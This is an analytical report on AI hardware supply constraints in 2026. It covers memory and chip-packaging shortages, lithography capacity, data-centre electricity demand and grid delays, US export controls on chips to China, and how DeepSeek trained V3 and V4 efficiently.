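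Memory is also taking a growing share of data-centre budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) estimated that DRAM and flash memory would make up 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected total spending to grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. These figures imply that spending on memory would more than double in 2027, while spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9%. That is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's forecast that its revenue will grow by about 70% in its next financial year, so TrendForce's 68% estimate for 2027 is probably too high.

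TrendForce expected price increases for ordinary DRAM to slow sharply by the end of 2026, with contract prices rising 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, compared with 93% to 98% in the first. One reason is that price caps in long-term contracts cover nearly half of purchases, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. Another is that makers of phones and computers have reached the limit of what they can pay.

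When caps hold prices down, sellers have to ration memory in other ways. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that manufacturers are restricting shipments and that industry sources expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. But TrendForce expects total shipments to keep growing. Both forecasts could be right if customers with long-term contracts get more memory and other customers get much less.

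### Logic, packaging and lithography in late 2026

Logic wafers have become a tighter limit since the period that Epoch AI studied. NVIDIA's Rubin chips and many other new products use the 3-nanometre process. By the second quarter of 2026, TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month, which still didn't meet demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). Three months later, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Amazon had obtained more 3-nanometre capacity for its AI chips, so AI chip designers could still get wafers despite the shortage.

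TSMC is expanding capacity in response. JPMorgan expects it to add capacity for 117,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028, two to three times what it usually adds in a year, according to UDN's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*.

Reports conflict on how scarce packaging capacity is. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* calls packaging the one part of the chain where the shortage is easing, and forecasts that the shortfall will halve to about 10% by the end of 2026. But it also quotes Wei as saying in July that tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. Centrum.cz's *TSMC zdraží pouzdření CoWoS o 20 %* reports an eight-month wait and a possible price rise of up to 20%.

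Buyers can turn to packaging companies other than TSMC. According to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, the research firm DIGITIMES expects orders for similar packaging at ASE and Amkor to grow 5.5-fold in 2027, mostly for server processors that no longer fit into TSMC's schedule. Amazon plans to use Intel's packaging for some of its AI chips in the first half of 2027.

Advanced logic and memory factories depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. ASML plans to ship about 85 of its standard EUV machines in 2027, 30% more than in 2026, but still expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 (Jacob, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*). It aims for 110 a year by 2028 and is considering perhaps a dozen more, but the first phase of its new site won't open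 until 2029 (Khaleej Times, *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, 2026).

One investor quoted there calls ASML "the bottleneck", though his firm owns ASML shares. A shortage of new machines limits how fast capacity can grow, but it doesn't reduce what existing factories produce. It also makes logic and memory makers compete, since a machine that goes to TSMC can't go to SK hynix.

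### Is memory the binding constraint?

Prices, purchase commitments and customers' behaviour all show that memory is very scarce. NVIDIA's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October 2026, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. NVIDIA also has to buy logic and packaging, so the fact that memory drove most of the increase is some evidence that it expects memory to be the one in short supply. But higher memory prices also inflate the total.

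Some customers want new memory suppliers. At NVIDIA's request, TSMC has begun work on DRAM with vertically stacked cells, according to *Компания TSMC рассматривает возможность выхода на рынок микросхем памяти для искусственного интеллекта* (2026), though neither company has commented. If TSMC goes ahead, it will have to build factories or buy and convert existing ones, so this won't relieve the current shortage.

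However, AI companies can outbid other buyers for scarce memory, and NVIDIA can absorb a large price increase. Its gross margin was still 74.8% in the quarter to October, and its data-centre revenue was 110% higher than a year earlier. At most, the shortage has slowed growth in the supply of AI chips, while shipments of phones and computers have fallen.

TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines are full, which suggests that packaging and memory limit the supply of AI chips at about the same level. If memory were the only limit, NVIDIA would order fewer logic dies, because it can't use them without HBM, and some packaging lines would stand idle. A shortage of logic wafers would be weaker evidence, since demand from other customers could explain it, whereas AI chips use most CoWoS capacity. If packaging and memory are both limits, one more HBM stack would do little to increase supply without the packaging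 to attach it.

Memory was probably the main limit on the supply of AI chips in the second half of 2025, when the packaging shortage had eased and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had sold out. For late 2026, the evidence points more to several limits of similar size than to one clear bottleneck. Memory is still the hardest to expand, because TSMC is adding logic capacity at a record pace and other companies can take over some packaging. More memory, logic or packaging would not help a data centre that lacks the power to run the chips it already has.

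### Effects on deployment and research

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CNBC that the shortage affects Google even though it designs its own chips, because it still relies on a few suppliers for key components. Financial Express' *Supply chain issues ‘a choke point’ for AI development* reports that he said the shortage was "constraining a lot of the deployment", with more demand for Gemini, Google's family of models, than the company could serve. It also constrained research "a little bit", because researchers need many chips to test whether a new idea works at large scale.

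Part of this difference may come from how Google divides its chips among research, customers and its own services. According to *AI infrastructure supply and demand*, Google has begun to sell its chips for use in customers' data centres while renting capacity from other companies. Hassabis's account is good evidence that chips are scarce at Google, but he was talking about any component for which a few suppliers lack capacity, not memory in particular.

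### Is some of the demand double ordering?

Some of the reported demand for memory may be duplicate orders. If a company needs 100 units and orders 100 from each of three suppliers, planning to cancel two of the orders, the suppliers together see demand for 300. If many buyers do this, new factories may open just as the extra orders disappear.

The TechRadar opinion article makes this argument about data centres. Applications to connect to Britain's electricity grid rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, largely because of data-centre projects. Developers who fear losing their place in the queue have reason to apply early and ask for more than they need. But the article treats the memory shortage as real, and advises looking at commitments that are expensive to reverse.

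By that standard, much of the demand for memory is firm. Suppliers and customers used to rely on handshake deals, but suppliers now want binding contracts of up to five years and prepayments of 25% to 30%, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. If the company in the example paid a 25% deposit on every order and lost two of the deposits, its memory would cost 50% more. Late in 2026, Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for server memory, and North American ones took most of the freed supply, according to UDN's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*. The North American companies would have had little reason to take more if their orders had been heavily inflated.

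Buyers who sign binding contracts may still be stockpiling. A company that expects prices to rise may buy next year's memory now and order less next year. A buyer who pays a deposit expects to need the memory but could be wrong. Some AI companies also buy chips with money from investors, including chipmakers, so their orders depend on that funding continuing.

### When the memory shortage might end

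Memory suppliers give the latest dates. In July 2026, SK hynix predicted that the memory shortage would peak in 2027 and last through 2030 (TechSpot, *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027*, 2026). It repeated the 2030 date in October. In November, the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expected the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and said that supply and demand were unlikely to balance before late 2028 (Herbst, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, 2026).

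These companies know their order books and construction schedules better than outsiders do, but they also benefit when customers expect memory to stay scarce, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. Reports of how much SK hynix has already sold differ. Hindustan Times reports that the company's DRAM and HBM are sold out through 2029, while Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that long-term contracts cover more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The first figure may include less binding agreements.

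Independent forecasters expect prices to start falling sooner. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that investors were already worried about oversupply. In its main forecast in late November, TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from early 2028. In its pessimistic case, they fall from the last quarter of 2027 because server makers buy less and run down their stocks, smaller cloud companies cut investment, and the US tightens export controls.

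The forecasts diverge most for 2028, when several new factories should start production. The research firm Counterpoint expects the industry's DRAM capacity to be 50% higher that year than in 2026, or about 22% growth a year. If demand for AI data centres grows faster than that, the shortage can continue, but if data-centre construction slows that year, the new factories could produce a glut.

Memory could still be expensive after prices fall. If the $48 DDR5 chip halved in price, it would still cost nearly three times as much as in October 2025.

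## Is electricity the limit?

A chip adds compute only once a data centre can power it. The largest AI sites now draw about as much electricity as a city, and in parts of the United States a new data centre can wait years for a grid connection. Yet electricity costs far less than the chips it runs, so developers can afford to pay several times the usual price for it. Both sides of the debate over whether power is the bottleneck mostly accept these facts, but they disagree about how much of the delay money can remove.

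### From compute to power

Suppose a training run has to do C FLOP in t seconds. On chips with a peak speed of s FLOP/s and a utilisation of u, it needs C/(s·u·t) chips. If each chip draws w watts, including its share of the server and the building, the power is

P = C·w / (s·u·t)

Doubling the compute doubles the power. Doubling the length of the run, the utilisation or the chips' speed per watt halves it.

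*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, an American electricity research institute, gives figures for xAI's Grok 3. The training run took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP on around 100,000 H100s and lasted perhaps 120 days. At peak speed the chips would have done 1.03 × 10^27 FLOP in that time, so utilisation was about 39%. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but a server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Networking, cooling and other overheads bring the total to about 1,500 watts per chip. For 100,000 chips that makes 150 MW, the reported capacity of the site. Over 240 days, xAI could have done the same run with 50,000 chips and 75 MW.

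At full power for 120 days, the site would have used 432,000 megawatt-hours, or 3.9 picojoules per FLOP. An H100 at peak speed uses 0.7 picojoules per FLOP. The difference comes from the low utilisation and from overheads that more than double each chip's power. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity cost at most $26 million, while EPRI puts the cost of the cluster at $7 billion.

### Where the forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts comes from

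EPRI expects the largest training runs to need 1 to 2 GW each by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The method is the formula above in terms of growth rates: growth in compute, divided by growth in efficiency and in the length of runs. With fourfold growth in compute, 40% in efficiency and 26% in length, power grows 2.3-fold a year, close to the 2.2-fold growth since 2018. For the years to 2030, EPRI changed some of the rates:

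| Factor | Recent growth per year | Assumed growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2-fold | 3.6- to 4.9-fold |
| Chip speed per watt | 26–40% | 33–52% |
| Length of the run | 26–50% | 10–20% |

The higher figure for efficiency allows for a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. EPRI drew many random combinations from these ranges and got median power growth of 2.6-fold a year, with 80% of results between 2.2- and 2.9-fold. On its trend line, the largest runs drew about 80 MW at the start of 2025. Growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year would raise that to between 4.1 and 16.4 GW by the start of 2030.

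The forecast is higher than the historical trend mainly because EPRI expects training runs to lengthen more slowly than they have so far, and estimates that the longest worthwhile run is 14 or 15 months. If developers can't lengthen their runs, they need more chips running at once to keep compute growing at the same rate. But they might accept slower growth in compute, and then the historical trend, which gives a figure near 4 GW, would be the better estimate.

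EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply this much power, or whether something else would limit training runs first. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year from Grok 3, it will reach 5 × 10^29 FLOP after five years, about 26 times the level at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect large clusters of H100s to lose efficiency. If that limit held runs to 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a 240-day run on chips four times as efficient as the H100 would need only about 0.9 GW, which the largest site can already supply.

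Developers could also split a training run between sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a possible 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first.

### How much electricity AI uses

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI site in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW for computing hardware. xAI's Colossus 2 had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

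The order of the three is uncertain, because about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. These figures also exclude cooling, which Epoch AI usually accounts for by multiplying by 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for others. With those factors, Colossus 2 would need more total power than New Carlisle (1.32 GW against 1.24 GW).

The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would reach about 3.6 GW by the second quarter of 2028. The largest site on Epoch AI's list, which Microsoft plans to finish in Wisconsin that quarter, would have 2.3 GW, so the known plans imply slower growth. But a larger site could still appear by then, because Epoch AI lists sites only after construction has started, and Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build a gigawatt site in two years or less.

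Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. A few months earlier, EPRI had assumed only 10 GW for that year, so even the present total is uncertain.

Energy statistics usually cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million megawatt-hours) in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Use by AI-focused centres grew 50%. In April 2026 the IEA projected that all data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, and in November it raised this to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

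These totals are small beside the world's electricity supply. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world consumption at 28,600 TWh in 2025 and forecasts that it will rise by about 1,050 TWh a year until 2027. Data centres would account for around 100 TWh of that annual rise, or about a tenth. Supplying them is difficult because so much of their demand is concentrated at a few sites.

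Data centres' capacity also differs from their consumption. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports the IEA's figure of 120 GW for the capacity of the world's data centres, with another 120 GW expected by 2030. Data centres running constantly at 120 GW would use about 1,050 TWh a year, roughly twice what they used in 2025.

The projections depend on two opposing trends. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but video generation, reasoning and work by AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. The IEA also lowered its outlook to allow for shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment. Its 1,000 TWh is therefore an estimate of how much electricity the industry will be able to use, which may be less than it wants.

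### Fuel, generation, connection and equipment

A "power shortage" can mean a lack of fuel, power plants, grid connections or the equipment to build any of these. The lead times below are for the United States and come from *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (CSIS, a Washington think tank, 2025), *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (Epoch AI, 2025) and *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026).

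| What is missing | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Fuel | Little or none for gas at a site near a pipeline |
| Generation | 18–24 months for small gas turbines, 36–48 months for large gas plants, mid-2030s for new reactor designs in large numbers |
| Grid connection | 55 months for the median power plant (2023), up to 7 years for a data centre in Northern Virginia |
| Equipment | Gas turbines ordered in 2025 might not run until 2030, and new transformers and power lines can take years |

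Fuel is the least of these problems in the United States, where CSIS describes natural gas as plentiful and close to its lowest price ever. Fuel matters more elsewhere. In 2026 the war in the Middle East disrupted shipments of liquefied natural gas through the Strait of Hormuz, and the IEA reports that gas prices in Asia and Europe rose to their highest level since 2022–23.

US generating capacity is scarcer than the national total suggests. American power plants have a combined capacity of 1,318 GW, 172 GW more than in 2010, but grid planners count only what they can rely on when demand peaks. PJM, the largest US grid, counts 95% of a nuclear plant's capacity, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. Replacing 1 GW of coal therefore takes about 6.5 GW of solar. CSIS estimates that US capacity counted this way has stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen.

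Before connecting a new plant or data centre, the grid operator simulates how the project would change the flow of power at peak demand and estimates the cost of any upgrades. The developer then decides whether to go on. If it withdraws, the operator may have to repeat the studies for projects further back in the queue, because those studies were based on upgrades that nobody will now build. Developers withdrew 72% of the requests they had made since 2000, many of them speculative or duplicates.

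The queues therefore exaggerate demand for electricity, as duplicate orders can for memory. By October 2025, data centres had asked to connect 143.5 GW to ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas. That is well above ERCOT's record demand of 85.9 GW. Worldwide, over 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large users are waiting to connect, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026).

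Equipment makers are expanding, but orders are growing faster. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. GE Vernova plans to increase its output from 20 GW a year in 2026 to 24 GW in 2028, and Siemens from 17 GW in 2024 to more than 30 GW in 2028.

### What a year of delay costs

Using one gigawatt for a year takes 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity, which cost about $530 million at $60 each. Building a gigawatt of data centre costs around $30 billion by the figure Epoch AI uses, or about $37 billion as calculated from EPRI's numbers, with half going to chips. If the lower figure is right, half of it again goes to chips, and the chips last five years and everything else fifteen, then capital costs $4 billion a year before interest, nearly eight times as much as the electricity. Tripling the price of electricity would raise the combined yearly cost by only 23%.

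Delay is much more expensive. If the chips and buildings are ready but have no power for a year, the developer loses $4 billion of their useful life. To avoid that loss, the developer could justify paying up to $460 per megawatt-hour that year on top of the normal $60. A developer with customers waiting would pay even more, since each megawatt-hour brought in about $1,430 in the first section's example.

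Developers often can't use this money to get a faster grid connection. US grid operators handle requests in the order they arrive and charge little for a place in the queue, so a valuable project can't pay to move ahead of a speculative one. *Works in Progress* proposes auctions for faster studies. Texas has a different remedy, called connect and manage, which lets a power plant start operating before grid upgrades are finished if it agrees to switch off when lines are overloaded. Other US grids offer something similar, but plants that accept it lose the payments for being available at peak demand, and 87% of requested capacity is for the slower, guaranteed service.

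Many developers instead generate their own power. When xAI's Memphis site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Suppose a 1 GW site pays twice the usual price for on-site power during a two-year wait for a grid connection. The extra electricity cost is about $1.1 billion, but the site gets two years of use from equipment whose capital cost is $4 billion a year.

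On-site power has its own delays, though. An AI data centre's load can swing by more than half of its capacity within a second, and there may be no grid to fall back on if a turbine fails. The IEA calculates that developers need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site uses. Turbines are also scarce, so the IEA doubts that on-site gas is always faster at large scale.

### Is power the binding constraint in the United States?

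CSIS calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. Its main evidence is that data-centre developers care more about getting power quickly than about its price, land or even access to chips. It also argues that the country has almost no spare power capacity, so every new gigawatt of data centres needs another gigawatt of reliable generation in the same region.

Epoch AI expects power shortages to delay construction by months, not years. It thinks US electricity supply stayed flat for decades because demand did, as the stable real price suggests. It therefore thinks the power industry has hardly begun to respond. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 also doesn't expect electricity to stop the growth of AI this decade.

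Epoch AI supports its case with a rough calculation. It expects US AI data centres to need 30 to 80 GW by 2030, but tests whether supply could meet 100 GW. GE Vernova and Siemens alone should produce over 200 GW of gas turbines by then. US customers provide 20% to 40% of their revenue, which suggests 40 to 80 GW for the US, and planners would count about four-fifths of that as reliable supply. Installing solar panels at the 2024 rate would add 200 GW, of which Epoch AI counts 20%, or 40 GW, as reliable. Using CSIS's figure of 13% would reduce that to 26 GW.

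Together these sources come to about 60 to 100 GW, which has to cover all new uses of electricity and the replacement of old plants. Other turbine makers will add to this, and AI companies can outbid other buyers, as they have done for memory. Demand of 30 GW looks easy to meet, but 100 GW would probably be hard unless data centres can also use capacity that is idle for most of the year.

Operators build grids for a few hours of peak demand, so much of the capacity is idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* describes a Duke University study of how many data centres the existing system could serve if they used less power at peaks. Epoch AI cites estimates of 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly use by 0.25%, and 126 GW if they cut it by 1%. To reach 0.25%, they would partly reduce their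 use for about 85 hours a year. For the 1 GW site above, the 0.25% cut would waste about $10 million of capital a year, a small price for an earlier connection.

CSIS's claim that there is no spare capacity is thus true of the peak hours and few others. How much flexible demand helps depends on whether data-centre operators will accept the cuts. Google has agreed to them in Indiana and Tennessee, but data-centre companies objected when PJM proposed a scheme that could become compulsory. Nobody has tried anything similar at close to 100 GW. Batteries would make the cuts easier, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

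PJM's capacity auctions, in which electricity suppliers pay power plants to be available at peak demand, are good evidence of regional scarcity. The total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in 2025, and PJM still couldn't buy as much capacity as it expected to need. According to *Works in Progress*, the bill would have been 63% lower if the grid had connected 30% of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more. So part of the apparent shortage of power plants is a shortage of grid connections. The $12.5 billion increase is about 2% of the $565 billion that the world invested in data centres in 2025, so it deters AI developers far less than it hurts households.

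The evidence from idle chips is weaker. CSIS reports that large cloud companies can't power all the chips they own, and Microsoft's chief executive has said the same of his company, but internal documents published in August 2026 seem to show that Microsoft has more power than its chips can use. Chip sales are also evidence against a general power shortage. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, and companies would have little reason to compete for new chips if most of them sat idle. However, some of those chips may be for sites that are still under construction.

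Plans for gas plants show how much developers will pay for early power, but they are a poor guide to future supply. By August 2026, the IEA had counted about 180 GW of planned US gas plants linked to data centres. In April, it found that only about a fifth of the on-site projects had started clearing land or building, and it expected on-site gas to provide 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030.

The strongest evidence against electricity being a hard limit is how much capacity developers have opened. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite, and their combined capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026. It should reach about 50 GW when the sites are complete. Developers might still have built faster with more power.

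A delay of months still matters because the industry grows so quickly. If the largest site doubles in size every ten months, delaying every project by six months makes the largest site at any given date about a third smaller. The effect also varies by place and use. Developers can put training sites wherever power is available soonest, and Louisiana and Mississippi, which had almost no data centres, have attracted projects of several gigawatts. A service that depends on Northern Virginia's fibre networks can't move so easily, and the wait for power there can be longer than the useful life of the chips.

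## What has China's shortage of chips shown about substitution?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of AI chips to China, which has plenty of electricity. These controls are therefore a natural experiment on how far other inputs can replace chips. The experiment is imperfect because Chinese companies have stockpiled chips, rented them abroad and smuggled them in.

### What the controls restricted

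The first rules covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links, so NVIDIA sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. A year later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the test of link speed with one of performance density, or arithmetic speed relative to chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Later rules turned to memory and then to rented computing:

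| Date | Input | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic and links | Restricts chips that are fast in both |
| October 2023 | Arithmetic | Extends the restrictions to the H800 |
| December 2024 | Memory | Restricts sales of HBM to China |
| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth and links | Requires a licence for the H20, a chip with slow arithmetic but fast memory |
| January 2026 | Arithmetic and memory | Allows case-by-case sales of the H200, a stronger chip |
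| November 2026 | Rented computing | Requires a licence for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale |

By late 2026, China was restricting imports too, so part of its chip shortage was its own choice. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval because the government wants companies to use domestic chips. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could do 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, far more than any known Chinese training run has used. In November, NVIDIA stopped shipping H200s to China without giving a reason.

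The November rule applies when Chinese companies get access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. That many H100s, running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, could do about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in three months.

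### How DeepSeek trained V3 with slower links

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. These chips do AI arithmetic as fast as H100s, but their NVLink connections run at 400 GB per second instead of 900. V3 is a mixture of experts, so its tokens must travel between chips to reach their experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this communication took about as long as the arithmetic, so the engineers ran the two at the same time.

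DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, which sends the most data, and let each token visit at most four servers. Each chip could send 50 GB per second between servers and about 160 GB per second within one, so a token crossed the slow network once per server and then used the faster links to reach its experts. A new schedule, DualPipe, overlapped one batch's communication with another's arithmetic. To make up for the slow links, DeepSeek also gave up some arithmetic capacity, reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each Hopper chip, or 15%, for communication.

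Training mostly in 8-bit arithmetic reduced memory use, and sending data to experts in 8 bits halved the traffic to them. The H800 adds 8-bit products with limited precision. This caused errors of nearly 2% in one test, so the engineers regularly moved partial sums to more precise units. In trials of about 1 trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

These measures kept the chips busy. V3 needed about 250 billion FLOP per training token, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, so 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Pretraining used 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged 386 trillion FLOP/s. That is 39% of the H800's 16-bit peak, about the same utilisation as Meta achieved with full-speed links. It is only a fifth of the 8-bit peak.

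Most of V3's savings in chip-hours came from the model's design, which activates only a small share of its parameters for each token. Llama 3.1 405B needed about ten times as many chip-hours for a similar number of tokens because it needed about ten times as much arithmetic per token. The communication work kept slow links between chips from cancelling V3's savings.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

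DeepSeek reports 2.788 million chip-hours for all of V3's training and prices them at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data. One estimate puts final runs at 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the same share applied to DeepSeek, its research compute would have cost about $56 million.

The $2 per chip-hour is also a rental price. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, buying the cluster would cost about $61 million before servers and buildings. V3 learned reasoning from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, but DeepSeek lists only 5,000 chip-hours for post-training, which probably excludes the cost of producing that R1 model. The $5.6 million is a plausible cost for repeating a known training method, but a poor guide to what it cost to develop that method.

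Slow links also limit how quickly users receive output. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates that the network between servers would limit the model to 67 tokens per second for each user even if communication were the only delay. With the much faster links of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a system of 72 linked chips, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200.

### What changed with V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active) and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula puts its pretraining compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times V3's. At V3's speed per chip, the cluster of 2,048 H800s that trained V3 could have pretrained V4-Pro in about 160 days.

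V4 saves much more memory than V3 did. With a million tokens in context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per generated token as the previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much space for its key-value cache, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Some layers merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens and read only the most relevant merged entries. Others merge many more tokens into each entry but read all the entries. Both kinds keep recent tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek says the cache is about 2% the size of the cache in a common grouped-query design. In Llama 3 70B, which uses such a design, a million tokens would fill 328 GB, and 2% of that is less than 7 GB.

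V4-Pro also needs less link bandwidth. Communication with experts takes less time than the arithmetic, and the engineers can overlap the two completely if each GB per second of bandwidth serves no more than 6.1 trillion FLOP/s. At that ratio, the H800's 160 GB per second within a server supports 983 trillion FLOP/s, well above the speed that V3 reached, but the 50 GB per second between servers supports only 307 trillion. DeepSeek advises chip designers not to add bandwidth beyond this balance point, because the extra chip area would bring little benefit.

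DeepSeek tested this communication scheme on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* describes V4 as partly designed for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips, and TrendForce reports that several Chinese chips could run it on the day of its release. Decoding suits such chips because it needs little arithmetic. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) quotes a rate of 1,850 tokens per second for each H800 that DeepSeek used to generate text with V3 and R1. At 74 billion FLOP per token, that rate uses 7% of the chip's peak 8-bit throughput.

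In *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pretraining large models. But Z.ai says it trained an image model entirely on domestic chips, and the delivery company Meituan makes a similar claim about its language model LongCat-2.0.

### Can cheap power make up for weaker chips?

China used about 9,850 TWh of electricity in 2024, according to its National Energy Administration, compared with roughly 4,100 TWh in the United States. Its consumption grew by over 600 TWh that year, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. But the United States leads in chips. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, it had about 75% of the computing performance and China about 15%. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's chips and counted them by location, so China's share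 excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 how Huawei's largest AI system compared with NVIDIA's:

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | 300,000 | 180,000 |
| Power, kilowatts | 559 | 145 |
| Trillion FLOP/s per watt | 0.54 | 1.24 |

Huawei's system needs 2.3 times as much power as NVIDIA's for the same peak speed, so a Chinese operator would need 2.3 GW to match 1 GW of NVIDIA systems. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the additional electricity would cost about $690 million a year, or 15% of the $4.5 billion annual cost of capital and electricity for the 1 GW site in the previous section. If the Chinese operator paid $26 per megawatt-hour, its electricity bill would equal that of the NVIDIA site at $60. Cheap power can therefore make up for the lower efficiency if the operator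 can get enough chips.

That is much harder. The 1 GW site would hold about 500,000 NVIDIA chips, and matching them would take 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. At that rate, making 1.6 million would take eight years. Other estimates of Huawei's output were several times higher, and output has probably grown since, but more electricity can't produce the missing chips.

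### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023 on its Capabilities Index. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated the gap between open and closed models at 4 to 8 months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but this is only an indirect measure of China's position.

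DeepSeek itself estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the leading models, based on reasoning benchmarks. In its internal tests of agent tasks, V4-Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was then five months old. On tests of knowledge, V4-Pro was still behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These gaps are surprisingly small given how little compute V4-Pro used. Its pretraining took about a fiftieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, or a twenty-fifth if half of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning. Yet DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro scores higher on standard reasoning benchmarks than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, both of which came out after Grok 4. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, they would account for only a factor of two over the nine months between Grok 4 and V4, leaving a factor of ten or more unexplained.

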